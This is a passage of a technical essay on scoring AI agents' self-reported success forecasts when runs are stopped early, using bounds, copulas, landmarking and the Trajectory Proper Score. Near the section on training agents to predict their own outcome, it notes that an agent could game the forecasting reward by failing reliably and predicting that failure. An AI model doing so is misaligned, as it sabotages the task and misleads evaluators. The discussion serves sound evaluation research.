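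The success rate at one horizon limits what it can be at another. By five and a half hours, two of the eight runs had succeeded and two had been cut off, so the success rate by then is between 2/8 and 4/8. If it was 4/8, both cut-off runs would have succeeded by then, and run 6's success at hour 6 would bring the 10-hour rate to exactly 5/8. The rate therefore cannot be 4/8 at both horizons, even though 4/8 is within the bounds for each.

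### Bounds around a calibration curve

An evaluator can bound a calibration curve by drawing it twice, first counting all unknown outcomes as failures and then counting them all as successes. If the smoothing method is a simple local average, the curve drawn with every outcome known must lie between these two. More complicated smoothing methods don't guarantee this.

The table returns to the first example of 100 forecasts, with some outcomes now missing for unknown reasons.

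| Forecast | Runs | Succeeded | Failed | Cut off | Lowest possible frequency | Highest possible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 7 | 31 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 0.467 | 0.800 |

The forecasts of 0.5 were too high even if all three cut-off runs in that group would have succeeded. The forecasts of 0.8 were too high unless all ten cut-off runs in that group would have succeeded. The forecasts of 0.2 could have been too high, too low or right. Overall, between 31 and 46 of the 100 runs would have succeeded, and the average forecast was 0.47, so the forecaster was at least slightly too optimistic. The integrated calibration index is between 0.02 and 0.16.

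These conclusions apply only to the 100 runs. Judging the forecaster in general also requires a margin of error outside each bound. With 30 runs, the 95% interval around 0.433 reaches 0.61, so the overconfidence at 0.5 could be chance. With 300 runs in the same proportions, the interval would reach only 0.49.

Bounds can also show what an evaluator would have to believe to prefer one forecaster to another. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.6 instead of 0.8 to the 30 runs in the last row and makes the same predictions as the first for all other runs. On the 20 known outcomes in that row, each forecaster has a total squared error of 4.4. Their ranking by Brier score therefore depends only on the ten cut-off runs, and the first forecaster is better only if more than seven of them would have succeeded. The evaluator can't observe that number but may have good reason to think it was seven or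 fewer.

### Narrowing the bounds

A range of 0.40 to 0.90 is too wide for most purposes, but outside knowledge can narrow it. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) tightens worst-case bounds by using medical knowledge about how long patients survive after dropping out. Similarly, if an evaluator is confident that people stopped only runs that looked worse than the others, the evaluator can assume that the stopped runs would have succeeded at most 80% of the time, which narrows the range to 0.40 to 0.80.

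Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, express this kind of knowledge as a ratio, ρ. It is the rate at which runs already cut off would be completing at a given time, divided by the rate among runs still under observation. Their estimate equals the Kaplan–Meier estimate when ρ is 1 and the worst-case bounds when ρ is 0 or infinity. The evaluator chooses the lowest and highest plausible values of ρ and calculates the estimate for each.

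In their example, 167 prostate cancer patients had died of either a heart attack, the event of interest, or an embolism or stroke, which counted as a cut-off. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at 51 months was 0.31, with worst-case bounds of 0.17 and 0.43. Restricting ρ to between 1/2 and 2 narrowed the range to 0.26–0.36.

The same choice would fail for the 100 runs. If the 10 failures among the runs that continued were still going at hour 10, the estimated success rate is approximately

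(40 + 50 × (1 − 0.2^ρ))/100

Values of ρ from 1/2 to 2 give rates from 0.68 to 0.88. If the stopped runs were the stuck ones, the true rate is 0.50, which corresponds to ρ = 0.14. Data from real monitors also suggest that ρ is well below 1. Wang and colleagues found that 24–53% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, compared with 73–83% of the others.

Dependence does not always matter this much. Slud and Rubinstein calculated the error in the Kaplan–Meier estimate for populations made up of groups with different death and dropout rates, and found it noticeable only when censoring was heavy and the two rates were closely related. In one such case, about two-thirds of the population was censored, and the estimate was 0.31 when true survival was 0.20.

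Assumptions about the shape of a distribution also narrow the range, sometimes misleadingly. Lindqvist describes an example from Bedford and Meilijson in which events and cut-offs both occur at constant observed rates. If both rates are 0.1 an hour, the worst-case bounds on success within 10 hours are 0.43 and 0.86. Assuming that completion times follow an exponential distribution raises the lower bound to 0.63, which equals the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The assumption therefore rules out the possibility that Kaplan–Meier is too optimistic, which is the main worry when people stop stuck runs.

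### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins two distributions with a chosen form and strength of dependence. Let S(t) be the share of runs that would still be unfinished at time t if nobody stopped any, and G(c) the probability that a run's cut-off time is later than c. A copula K gives the joint probability:

P(T > t, C > c) = K(S(t), G(c))

If completion time and cut-off time are independent, the copula is K(u, v) = u × v. For other copulas, Kendall's τ is a common measure of how strongly the two times depend on each other. It is the probability that, of two randomly chosen runs, the one that would complete later also has the later cut-off time, minus the probability that it has the earlier one. It therefore ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 under independence.

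If the evaluator knows the copula, the records are enough to estimate S, as Zheng and Klein (1996) showed in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*. Their method is called the copula-graphic estimator. Rivest and Wells (2001), in *A Martingale Approach to the Copula-Graphic Estimator for the Survival Function*, derived an explicit formula for it. The formula applies to Archimedean copulas, which use a decreasing function φ, with φ(1) = 0, to turn the joint probability into a sum:

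φ(share still under observation) = φ(S) + φ(G)

When a run completes, S falls but G does not change. The increase in φ(S) is therefore the same as the increase in φ of the share under observation, which the evaluator can calculate. With n runs in total, nⱼ under observation just before time tⱼ and dⱼ completing then, adding up the increases gives

φ(S(t)) = sum of [φ((nⱼ − dⱼ)/n) − φ(nⱼ/n)] over all completion times tⱼ ≤ t

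Under independence, φ(u) = −log u. Each term becomes −log(1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), so S(t) is the product of the fractions 1 − dⱼ/nⱼ, which is the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

The share of the 100 runs still under observation falls from 0.5 just after hour 5 to 0.1 at hour 10, so φ(S) = φ(0.1) − φ(0.5). Under independence, S is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the success rate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. The table shows the results for two common Archimedean families. For the Frank copula, φ(u) = −log[(e^(−θu) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)], and for the Clayton copula, φ(u) = u^(−θ) − 1, where θ sets the strength of the dependence.

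| Kendall's τ | Success by 10 hours, Frank | Success by 10 hours, Clayton |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.42 | – |
| −0.50 | 0.52 | – |
| −0.25 | 0.68 | – |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Every row fits the log equally well. The Clayton column has no negative values because the usual form of the Clayton copula, with θ above zero, allows only positive dependence. According to Foomani, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring*, the Clayton copula also makes dependence stronger at later times, while the Frank copula spreads it more evenly.

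It is easy to get the sign of τ wrong when borrowing methods from medicine. In an example from Foomani and colleagues, sicker patients leave a study to try other treatments. They would have died sooner than the patients who stayed, so early dropout goes with early death and τ is positive. For agents, the event is completion, and stuck runs would complete late or never, so stopping them early makes τ negative. *The C-index illusion* (2026) tested the sensitivity of its evaluation scores on data from the storage company Backblaze by raising τ from 0 to 0.75 in a Clayton copula. The same check on the 100 runs would give success rates from 0.80 to 0.90, well above 0.50.

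### A Brier score for dependent censoring

Dependence also distorts forecast scores. Foomani and colleagues scored the exact model that had generated their simulated data, with and without censoring. The difference between the two Brier scores grew from 0.014 at τ = 0.01 to 0.031 at τ = 0.8. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025; since revised) proposes a Brier score that uses a copula to reduce this error.

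They first estimate S with the copula-graphic estimator. For a case cut off at time c, they then calculate the average event time among cases that last beyond c:

c + (area under S after time c)/S(c)

The method treats this average as the true event time. Each case with an observed event has a weight of 1. Each cut-off case has a weight of 1 − S(c), so early cut-offs count for less. The score is the weighted average of the squared errors, which is also averaged over a range of horizons.

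To test the score, Lillelund and colleagues needed data with known event times. They started from 12 real datasets, ten medical and two about customers or employees leaving, and fitted models of when events and censoring happened. They drew new event and censoring times from these models, then hid some of the patients' or customers' characteristics in three of four versions of the experiment. Hidden characteristics that affect both times make the two times dependent. They trained five prediction models on the resulting data and compared each estimated score with the score from the true event times.

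The average error was 12–16% lower than with ordinary weights from a Kaplan–Meier curve. When no characteristics were hidden, for example, it fell from 0.101 to 0.089. In that same case, the error fell from 0.156 to 0.090 on one dataset but rose from 0.125 to 0.134 on another.

Much of the improvement didn't come from the copula. The improvement fell to 4–8% without the reduced weights for early cut-offs, and to 1–3% when Kaplan–Meier replaced the copula-graphic estimator.

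The new score was also less reliable for choosing between models. A score can be closer to the truth for each model and still put the models in the wrong order. Lillelund and colleagues counted how often each score identified at least two of the three best models. Ordinary weighting did so in at least 33 of 40 experiments on every dataset, but the new score did so in only 13 of 40 on two of the datasets. Picking three of the five models at random would succeed in 28 of 40 on average.

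In separate simulations, they deliberately used the wrong copula. They analysed Clayton data with a Frank copula and the reverse, assumed the wrong strength of dependence, and generated data from a copula outside the Archimedean group. Dependence still affected the new score less than it affected ordinary weighting. This is encouraging because Zhang, Ling and Zhang (2024), in *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees*, warn that a wrong copula can substantially increase bias. However, the simulations included only zero or positive dependence. The error was also not always smallest when the assumed strength was correct, because the score tends to be slightly too high and assuming stronger dependence can offset this.

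With real data, the evaluator has to choose a copula. Lillelund and colleagues suggest fitting several copulas and an independent model, then using the independent model unless a copula fits better. But Tsiatis's result means that some independent model always fits perfectly. A copula can fit better only because the analyst has assumed particular shapes for the two time distributions, so a better fit may mean only that those shapes are wrong. Lillelund and colleagues don't claim that the selected copula is the true one, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different copula families and strengths of dependence.

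A further problem is that some agent runs would never succeed. Their completion time is infinite, so the average for any group that includes them is also infinite. This violates the assumption, in the theory behind the score, that times beyond the end of the observation period contribute nothing to the average.

Even with finite times, replacing an uncertain outcome with an average time can make a bad forecast score better than a correct one. Suppose 100 runs are cut off at the same moment, each with a 0.4 probability of completing by the horizon, and their average completion time is after the horizon. All 100 are then scored as failures, so a forecast of 0 gets a perfect score of 0, while the correct forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16. With the true outcomes, the forecast of 0 would score 0.40 on average, and the correct forecast would score better, at 0.24.

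Lillelund and colleagues also tried replacing each unknown outcome with the estimated probability of the event. This avoids the problem of average times, but it uses the same probability curve for everyone. In the earlier example of 200 runs with perfect forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, where the evaluator stopped a random half at hour 5, every cut-off run would have a probability of 0.5. The Brier score would be 0.25 instead of the true 0.16, and the forecasts would look too extreme. As with pseudo-values, calculating the curve separately for each forecast solves the problem.

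The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, so even a perfect estimate of it would not isolate calibration. Lillelund and colleagues leave copula-based calibration measures to future work. An evaluator could get a rough calibration curve by grouping similar forecasts and calculating the copula-graphic estimate within each group, using several values of τ.

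### Bounds or copulas?

Bounds are the better starting point because they can't be wrong about the runs in the sample. They also handle wrong answers easily, whereas the copula-graphic formula allows only for completions and cut-offs. When few outcomes are missing, bounds may be all the evaluator needs.

When many runs are cut off, copulas can show how strong the dependence would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a forecaster gave each of the 100 runs a 0.7 probability of completing the task. The worst-case bounds of 0.40 and 0.90 don't show whether 0.7 was too high or too low. With a Frank copula, the forecast was too low if τ is zero or positive, and too high if τ is below about −0.2.

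The narrower range from a copula comes entirely from assumptions. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It reports that combining the results for all copula families recovers the sharpest possible bounds, while any single family usually gives a much narrower range.

Few evaluators could say whether a τ of −0.2 is plausible for their runs, but they can more easily judge how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Since 40 runs are known to have succeeded, the forecast of 0.7 was too high if fewer than 30 of the 50 stopped runs would have succeeded. Evidence from people who watched the runs, or from similar runs that nobody stopped, may be enough to judge whether 30 is realistic.

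## How can probabilities reported during a run be scored?

A forecast made before a run starts can use only what is known about the task and the agent. During the run, the agent or an outside observer can see what has happened so far and revise the forecast at every step. At each step the right value is the continuation probability, which Raghu and colleagues write as

qₜ = P(Y = 1 | Hₜ)

Y is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 otherwise, and Hₜ is everything recorded up to step t. qₜ is the share of copies that would succeed if an evaluator copied the run many times at step t and let each copy continue with the same agent and software.

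### A target that moves

The continuation probability can rise after a useful discovery and fall after a mistake. In the earlier example of 100 runs, it starts at 0.5 for every run. By hour 5 it is 0.8 for the on-track half and 0.2 for the stuck half. These still average 0.5, because the average of the possible later values always equals the current one. A forecaster who expects an estimate to fall should therefore lower it immediately.

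Agents often break this rule. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how eight models assessed their own performance while controlling agents in an environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate during the run but were still too high at the end.

More information does not always improve forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after each task. The estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review of the finished work, though the differences were not always significant.

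An agent may instead report how confident it is in each step, but multiplying these numbers doesn't generally give the probability that the whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that must both succeed, each with probability 1/2. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, the run succeeds half the time. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the run never succeeds. The step confidences are perfectly calibrated in both cases, and their product is always 1/4. Multiplication works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

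A forecaster other than the agent can also estimate the probability. *Divergent Paths* estimates the continuation probability from the run's history and a small set of finished runs of the same task with known outcomes. An evaluator can score this estimate the same way as the agent's own.

### Landmarking

Pseudo-value regression does not allow a forecast that changes over time. Landmarking avoids this problem by using each run's forecast at one moment, which is a single fixed number. The evaluator chooses a time s, called the landmark, keeps only the runs still going then, and compares their forecasts at s with what happened afterwards. Van Houwelingen (2007), in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*, advocated the approach for building medical prediction models, fitting each model to the people still at risk at the landmark.

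In the eight-run example, suppose the landmark is at 2.5 hours and the horizon is still 10 hours from the start. Run 1 has already succeeded and the evaluator has already stopped run 2, so six runs remain. Their weights must reflect only cut-offs after the landmark. *tdCoxSNN* (2023), which predicts medical outcomes from measurements that change over time, gives the standard adjustment. If G(u) is the probability of escaping a cut-off before time u, the probability for a run still under observation at s is

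G(u | s) = G(u)/G(s)

Here G(2.5) is 6/7 and G is 9/14 after hour 5, so the probability of avoiding the later cut-off is 3/4. Runs observed past hour 5 therefore have a weight of 4/3. The last column of the table gives pseudo-values, which we calculate by leaving out one of the six runs at a time.

| Run | What happened | Weight | Weight × outcome | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct at 3 hours | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
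| 4 | Wrong at 4 hours | 1 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 5 | Cut off at 5 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 6 | Correct at 6 hours | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1.333 |
| 7 | Still going at 10 hours | 4/3 | 0 | −0.167 |
| 8 | Still going at 10 hours | 4/3 | 0 | −0.167 |

The last two columns each add up to 2.333, so the estimated success rate among runs that reach the landmark is 2.333/6, or 0.389. The evaluator can then draw a calibration curve as before, with the forecasts made at 2.5 hours on the horizontal axis.

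Medical researchers have used both versions. *Dynamic Pseudo-Observations* (Nicolaie, van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2013) extended pseudo-values to predictions that are updated over time when there are competing outcomes. *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with time-dependent covariates* (2013) used pseudo-values to calculate a Brier score at each of several landmarks. *Landmark Proportional Subdistribution Hazards Models for Dynamic Prediction of Cumulative Incidence Functions* (2019) adds a simpler check, which divides the number of events between the landmark and the horizon by the number predicted. If the six forecasts above added up to 3.5, the ratio would be 2.333/3.5, or 0.67, so the forecasts would be too high on average.

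The calibmsm package by Pate and colleagues combines landmarking with both weights and pseudo-values. To check forecasts only for runs that are stuck at the landmark, an evaluator can estimate the weights from those runs alone or from all runs still going. Using all of them is more precise, but it is biased if stuck runs have a different chance of being stopped than the others.

Little data is left for checking predictions made at late landmarks. Pate and colleagues checked five-year predictions made 100 days after a transplant, for patients who had neither recovered nor had an adverse event by then. Calibration looked very poor, and the calibration curve for the probability of remaining in that state sloped the wrong way. But the confidence intervals were very wide, and for two of the four outcomes the poor calibration could have been due to chance.

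The runs that reach a late landmark also differ from the rest, because runs that succeeded or failed quickly have already ended. A change in calibration between landmarks may therefore reflect only a change in the mix of tasks, as with curves for different horizons.

Landmarking can help with progress-dependent stopping if the forecasts already reflect the reason for the stops. Suppose the evaluator stops four in five of the 50 stuck runs at hour 5 and sets the landmark just afterwards. A forecaster who gives the on-track runs 0.8 and the stuck runs 0.2 at the landmark still looks perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 50 on-track runs and two of the 10 remaining stuck runs succeed. A forecaster who still gives every run 0.5 appears too pessimistic, because 70% of the remaining runs succeed. The evaluator still needs weights or pseudo-values to account for any cut-offs after the landmark.

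### The Trajectory Proper Score

Landmarking produces a separate curve for each chosen time. To compare forecasters, an evaluator may want one number for all the forecasts in a run. Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), a weighted sum of the scores at each step:

TPS = sum of wₜ × S(Fₜ, Y) over steps t = 1 to T

Fₜ is the forecast probability of success at step t, T is the number of steps, wₜ is a positive weight and S is a proper scoring rule. The main rule used is the log score, which is log F if the run succeeds and log(1 − F) if it fails. It uses the natural logarithm, so scores are measured in nats. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.105 if the run succeeds and −2.303 if it fails.

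Their default weights emphasise early forecasts, when there is still time to act on them:

wₜ = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1))

For a run of four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the forecasts are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 and the run succeeds, the score is

0.4 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.9 = −0.578

To see why the score rewards honesty, consider one step. If the continuation probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected log score of

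q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is highest. The same is true at every step, whatever the forecasts at other steps. Since the weights are positive, the forecaster maximizes the expected total only by reporting the continuation probability at every step. This result does not require the steps to be independent.

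The proof requires weights that are fixed in advance, but the default weights depend on the run's length, which the forecaster learns only at the end. Suppose half of all runs succeed after nine steps and half fail after 19, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The first forecast then has a weight of 0.2 in a successful run and 0.1 in a failed one. A first forecast of 2/3 therefore has the best expected score, although the true probability of success is 1/2. Raghu and colleagues say that the theorem applies within each fixed length, but a forecaster who does not know the length still has an incentive to report 2/3. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving step t the same weight in every run.

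Simpler summaries, such as a Brier score calculated from the average of a run's forecasts, can reward exaggeration. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.5 at the first step and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. An honest forecaster's average is then 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 too close to 0.5. A forecaster who exaggerates the second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 has an average of exactly 0.7 or 0.3 and gets a better expected score.

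Calibration error alone doesn't penalize a forecaster who gives every run the overall success rate, but the TPS does. If half of the runs have a 0.8 chance of success and half have a 0.2 chance, always predicting 0.5 gives an expected log score of −0.69, while predicting the true probabilities gives −0.50. Like the Brier score, the TPS doesn't measure calibration separately, so the evaluator still needs calibration curves.

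### Scoring a cut-off run

If the evaluator stops a run at step Z, there is no outcome with which to score the forecasts up to that point. The exact version of the TPS uses the continuation probability at the stopping point, q_Z, to average over the two possible outcomes. Each forecast up to step Z scores

q_Z × S(Fₜ, 1) + (1 − q_Z) × S(Fₜ, 0)

This version relies on the same two assumptions about stopping as before:

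T* ⊥ C | X

Y ⊥ (C, Δ) | H_Z

T* is the step at which the outcome, right or wrong, would be settled. The first assumption is independent censoring. The second is that stopping a run adds no information beyond its recorded history. Under the second assumption, the evaluator can use q_Z, which describes all runs with the same history, for the runs that were cut off.

When q_Z is unknown, Raghu and colleagues offer the shortcut of setting it to zero, which counts every cut-off run as a failure. The table shows the log scores for one forecast in a cut-off run with a continuation probability of 0.7.

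| Forecast | Exact score | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.64 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | −2.30 |

The exact score is highest for the correct forecast of 0.7, and it penalises 0.9 for overconfidence. The shortcut always gives a lower forecast a higher score, so on this run a forecast of 0 would score best.

A forecaster usually doesn't know which runs will be cut off, so the incentive is weaker across a whole evaluation. Raghu and colleagues prove that the shortcut rewards forecasts of the probability that a run will both succeed and avoid being cut off. If the evaluator cuts off a random 40% of runs that have a continuation probability of 0.7, the best forecast is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. This is the probability of success under the limit actually used, and the shortcut is the right score if the forecaster was asked for that probability.

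To use the exact score, the evaluator has to estimate q_Z, either by continuing the run several times or with a model that predicts success from the run's history. The model must be separate from the forecaster under test, or the forecaster would be scored partly against its own predictions. The estimates only need to be right on average among runs with the same history at the step being scored.

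Raghu and colleagues tried the first option on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They took 100 runs that had hit a seven-step limit and continued each one up to ten times. At least five continuations gave a usable outcome for 87 of the runs. The average continuation probability was 0.24, but 67.8% of these runs never succeeded, while 23.0% succeeded more than half the time.

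| Forecast | Shortcut | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence, recalibrated | −0.469 | −0.574 |
| Based on uncertainty about the next token, recalibrated | −0.437 | −0.598 |
| Same probability for every run | −0.596 | −0.645 |
| Agent's stated confidence, unadjusted | −1.925 | −1.287 |

The shortcut scored the low, recalibrated forecasts too favorably and the agent's original, very confident ones too unfavorably. It also ranked the token-based forecast above the agent's recalibrated confidence, while the exact score ranked it below. That gap is only 0.024 nats, so the change in order could be due to chance, but the shortcut isn't reliable enough to choose between similar forecasters.

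### Results on Tau2-Bench and WebShop

All these experiments used one model, Gemma 4 31B, in one harness that alternates between reasoning and actions. The proofs do not depend on that choice, but the sizes of the effects could differ for other agents.

Tau2-Bench tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated customer. In 201 runs with known outcomes, the agent succeeded 44.3% of the time, but its stated confidence was usually 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the confidence values by fitting a logistic curve to half of the runs and applying it to the other half, which changed these three values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

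Recalibration improved the TPS by 5.67 nats, from −6.351 to −0.679. Ranking accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, changed by only 0.010. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, which recalibration barely changed, so it could not show that the original probabilities were far too high.

However, the 5.67 depends heavily on how close forecasts can be to 0 or 1. A forecast of 1.00 for a failed run has a log score of minus infinity, so Raghu and colleagues kept every forecast at least 0.000001 away from 0 and 1. This made the worst possible score for a step −13.8, whereas a margin of 0.001 would have made it −6.9. With a version of the TPS based on the Brier score, which needs no such adjustment, the score changed from −0.543 to −0.243. Recalibration also added almost no information about which runs would succeed.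 The recalibrated forecasts scored only 0.008 nats better than forecasting the overall success rate for every run.

WebShop, in which agents look for products in a simulated online shop, had many more unfinished runs. Of 500 runs, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 that ended in malformed output, since those failures probably reflected how the agent was doing. Of the rest, 163 completed after about 10 steps on average, and 145 reached the 30-step limit. The agent's stated confidence was almost the same in the completed runs as in those that reached the limit.

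The recalibrated confidence scored −0.816 on the completed runs alone. Including the other 145 runs through the shortcut, which counts them as failures, raised the score to −0.657. The score rose because the recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 scores log 0.62, or −0.48, when a run counts as a failure, which is better than the average for completed runs. This increase does not show that the forecasts were more accurate, because nobody knows how those 145 runs would have ended. If all of them would have succeeded, the overall score would have been about −0.89.

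A constant forecast gained 0.162 nats from the change, slightly more than the 0.159 gained by the agent's confidence. The only signal with an average forecast above 0.5 lost 2.07 nats. Whether a signal gained or lost therefore depended on whether its forecasts were low or high.

The published scores also imply that about 118 of the 163 completed runs succeeded, or 72%. An average forecast of 0.38 is far too low for those runs, but it matches 118/308, the success rate when every run that reached the limit counts as a failure. The recalibration appears to have counted those runs as failures, as the shortcut does, which would explain why the shortcut favoured the recalibrated forecasts.

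### Training agents to predict their own outcome

A proper score can also serve as a training signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to state at every step how confident it was that the current attempt would succeed. A stated confidence of c earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

which is highest on average when c is the continuation probability. In the main experiment, the agent made six attempts at each household task in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and training also rewarded success. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, all with an extra term that affected how the confidences were spread.

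| Measure on new ALFWorld tasks | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Calibration error, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.051–0.133 |
| Ranking accuracy, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Ranking accuracy between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

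Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and success rate after grouping similar confidences. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Its ranking also improved because it recognised earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, but that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks for each version, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

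In a second environment, the text-adventure game TextWorld, ranking between attempts at the same task did improve by 0.070 over the first three steps. Hathidara could not determine whether this came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

Scores pooled over all steps can mislead because longer runs count more. Successful runs made up 20.1% of ALFWorld attempts before training but only 5.7% of steps, so failed runs were about four times as long on average. An agent that always stated 0.057 would have had almost no calibration error over all steps, yet at the first step its forecast would have been far below the true success rate of 0.20. Ranking accuracy has a similar problem. In tests on recorded runs, training raised it to 0.681 in ALFWorld, 0.722 in TextWorld and 0.850 in WebShop. A simple model that used only the step number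 and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. Landmarking removes the effect of the step number by comparing forecasts made at the same step.

An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts also chooses the actions that affect the outcome. The reward is highest when the outcome is certain, so the agent could in principle earn more by failing reliably and predicting the failure. Raghu and colleagues also advise against using their score alone to train an agent's behaviour, because changing the behaviour changes the runs being forecast. Hathidara's agents were rewarded for success as well as for accurate forecasts, and their completion rate did not fall noticeably.

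Hathidara counted unfinished runs as failures rather than treating them as censored. Each attempt could last up to 30 steps, and Y was 1 only if the agent solved the task within that limit. The agent therefore learned to predict success within 30 steps, although its instructions asked whether the attempt would "ultimately succeed". Its confidences could be too low for an evaluator who allowed 60 steps.

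## How should an evaluation budget be spent so that calibration can be measured?

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can start many runs and stop them early, or start fewer and let them continue to the horizon. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the first of three hours accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of solved tasks, and the third for 51% of spending and 21% of solved tasks. Later hours cost more because every step resends a longer history to the model. With a one-hour limit, the same money would pay for more than five times as many runs.

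Those runs would work very well for checking one-hour forecasts but would leave most three-hour outcomes unknown. Early results can also be misleading. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents optimise AI infrastructure, the model leading halfway through the time budget did not finish first on three tasks, and 33 of 150 runs improved their scores by more than 10% in the second half.

The best run length depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates an agent's total reward by spreading a fixed number of steps over runs of different lengths. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) adjusts those lengths as results come in, and gives the example of a problem where only the first step earns a reward, so the whole budget should go to first steps. Completion forecasts are closer to the opposite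 case, because the result comes at the end of the run.

### Continuing a random share of runs

If a monitor stops every stuck run, the evaluator can't observe how any of those runs would have ended, so positivity fails. The evaluator can restore positivity by letting a randomly chosen share p of stuck runs continue and giving each of those runs a weight of 1/p.

Suppose 200 runs are unfinished at hour 5, and the horizon is 10 hours. As in the earlier example, half are on track and have an 80% chance of success, while the other half are stuck and have a 20% chance. The evaluator lets every on-track run continue and gives each stuck run a 0.25 chance of continuing. On average, 25 stuck runs continue and five of them succeed. With weights of 4, the estimated success rate is

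(80 + 4 × 5)/200 = 0.50

which is correct. The table compares three policies, assuming that every run that continues lasts until hour 10. The last column gives the number of runs, all taken to the horizon, that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Policy at hour 5 | Total hours | Estimated success rate | Equivalent number of full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every run | 2,000 | 0.50 | 200 |
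| Continue a quarter of stuck runs | 1,625 | 0.50 | 91 |
| Stop every stuck run | 1,500 | between 0.40 and 0.90 | – |

Continuing only a quarter of the stuck runs saves 19% of the hours but loses more than half of the precision, leaving the equivalent of 91 full runs. The doubly robust method would raise that to 102. However, the same 1,625 hours would be enough for 162 full runs, so an evaluator who only wants to measure calibration should start fewer runs and not stop any before the horizon.

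Random continuation makes more sense if the monitor will stop runs anyway, as it might when people use the agent for real work. In that case, continuing some runs takes an extra 125 hours and gives an estimate instead of a range of 0.40 to 0.90. Random continuation can also save time if the monitor acts early and is rarely wrong. If the monitor acted at hour 1 and stuck runs had only a 2% chance of success, continuing a quarter of them would bring the total to 1,325 hours. The doubly robust estimate would be as precise as one from 178 full runs, which would take 1,780 hours.

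The evaluator can draw each run's time limit at random before the run starts, instead of watching for stuck runs. For example, half of the runs could have a limit of two hours, a quarter five hours and a quarter 10 hours. The evaluator can then use every run to check two-hour forecasts, and give runs still going after five hours a weight of 4 when checking 10-hour forecasts. Runs take at most 4.75 hours on average. The evaluator should hide the limits from the agents.

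Medical researchers have used a similar method, called double sampling, to find out what happened to patients who dropped out of a study. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,977 adults in an HIV programme in Kenya, 3,624 of whom had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether 621 of them were alive. Without that information, estimated mortality one year after enrolment was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that the outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%, and weighting the outreach results to represent all dropouts raised it to between 9.2% and 9.9%.

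The programme gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment rather than choosing purely at random. Its workers also failed to reach many of the patients they looked for, and those patients may have differed from the ones they reached. An evaluator of agents can avoid both problems by choosing runs with a random number generator and saving the state of every stopped run.

### Which runs should get more of the budget?

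The continuation probability p can vary between runs, as long as the evaluator knows it for each run. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) recommends collecting outcomes mainly where a model's predictions are uncertain and using the predictions to fill in the rest. Its estimator has the same doubly robust form as before.

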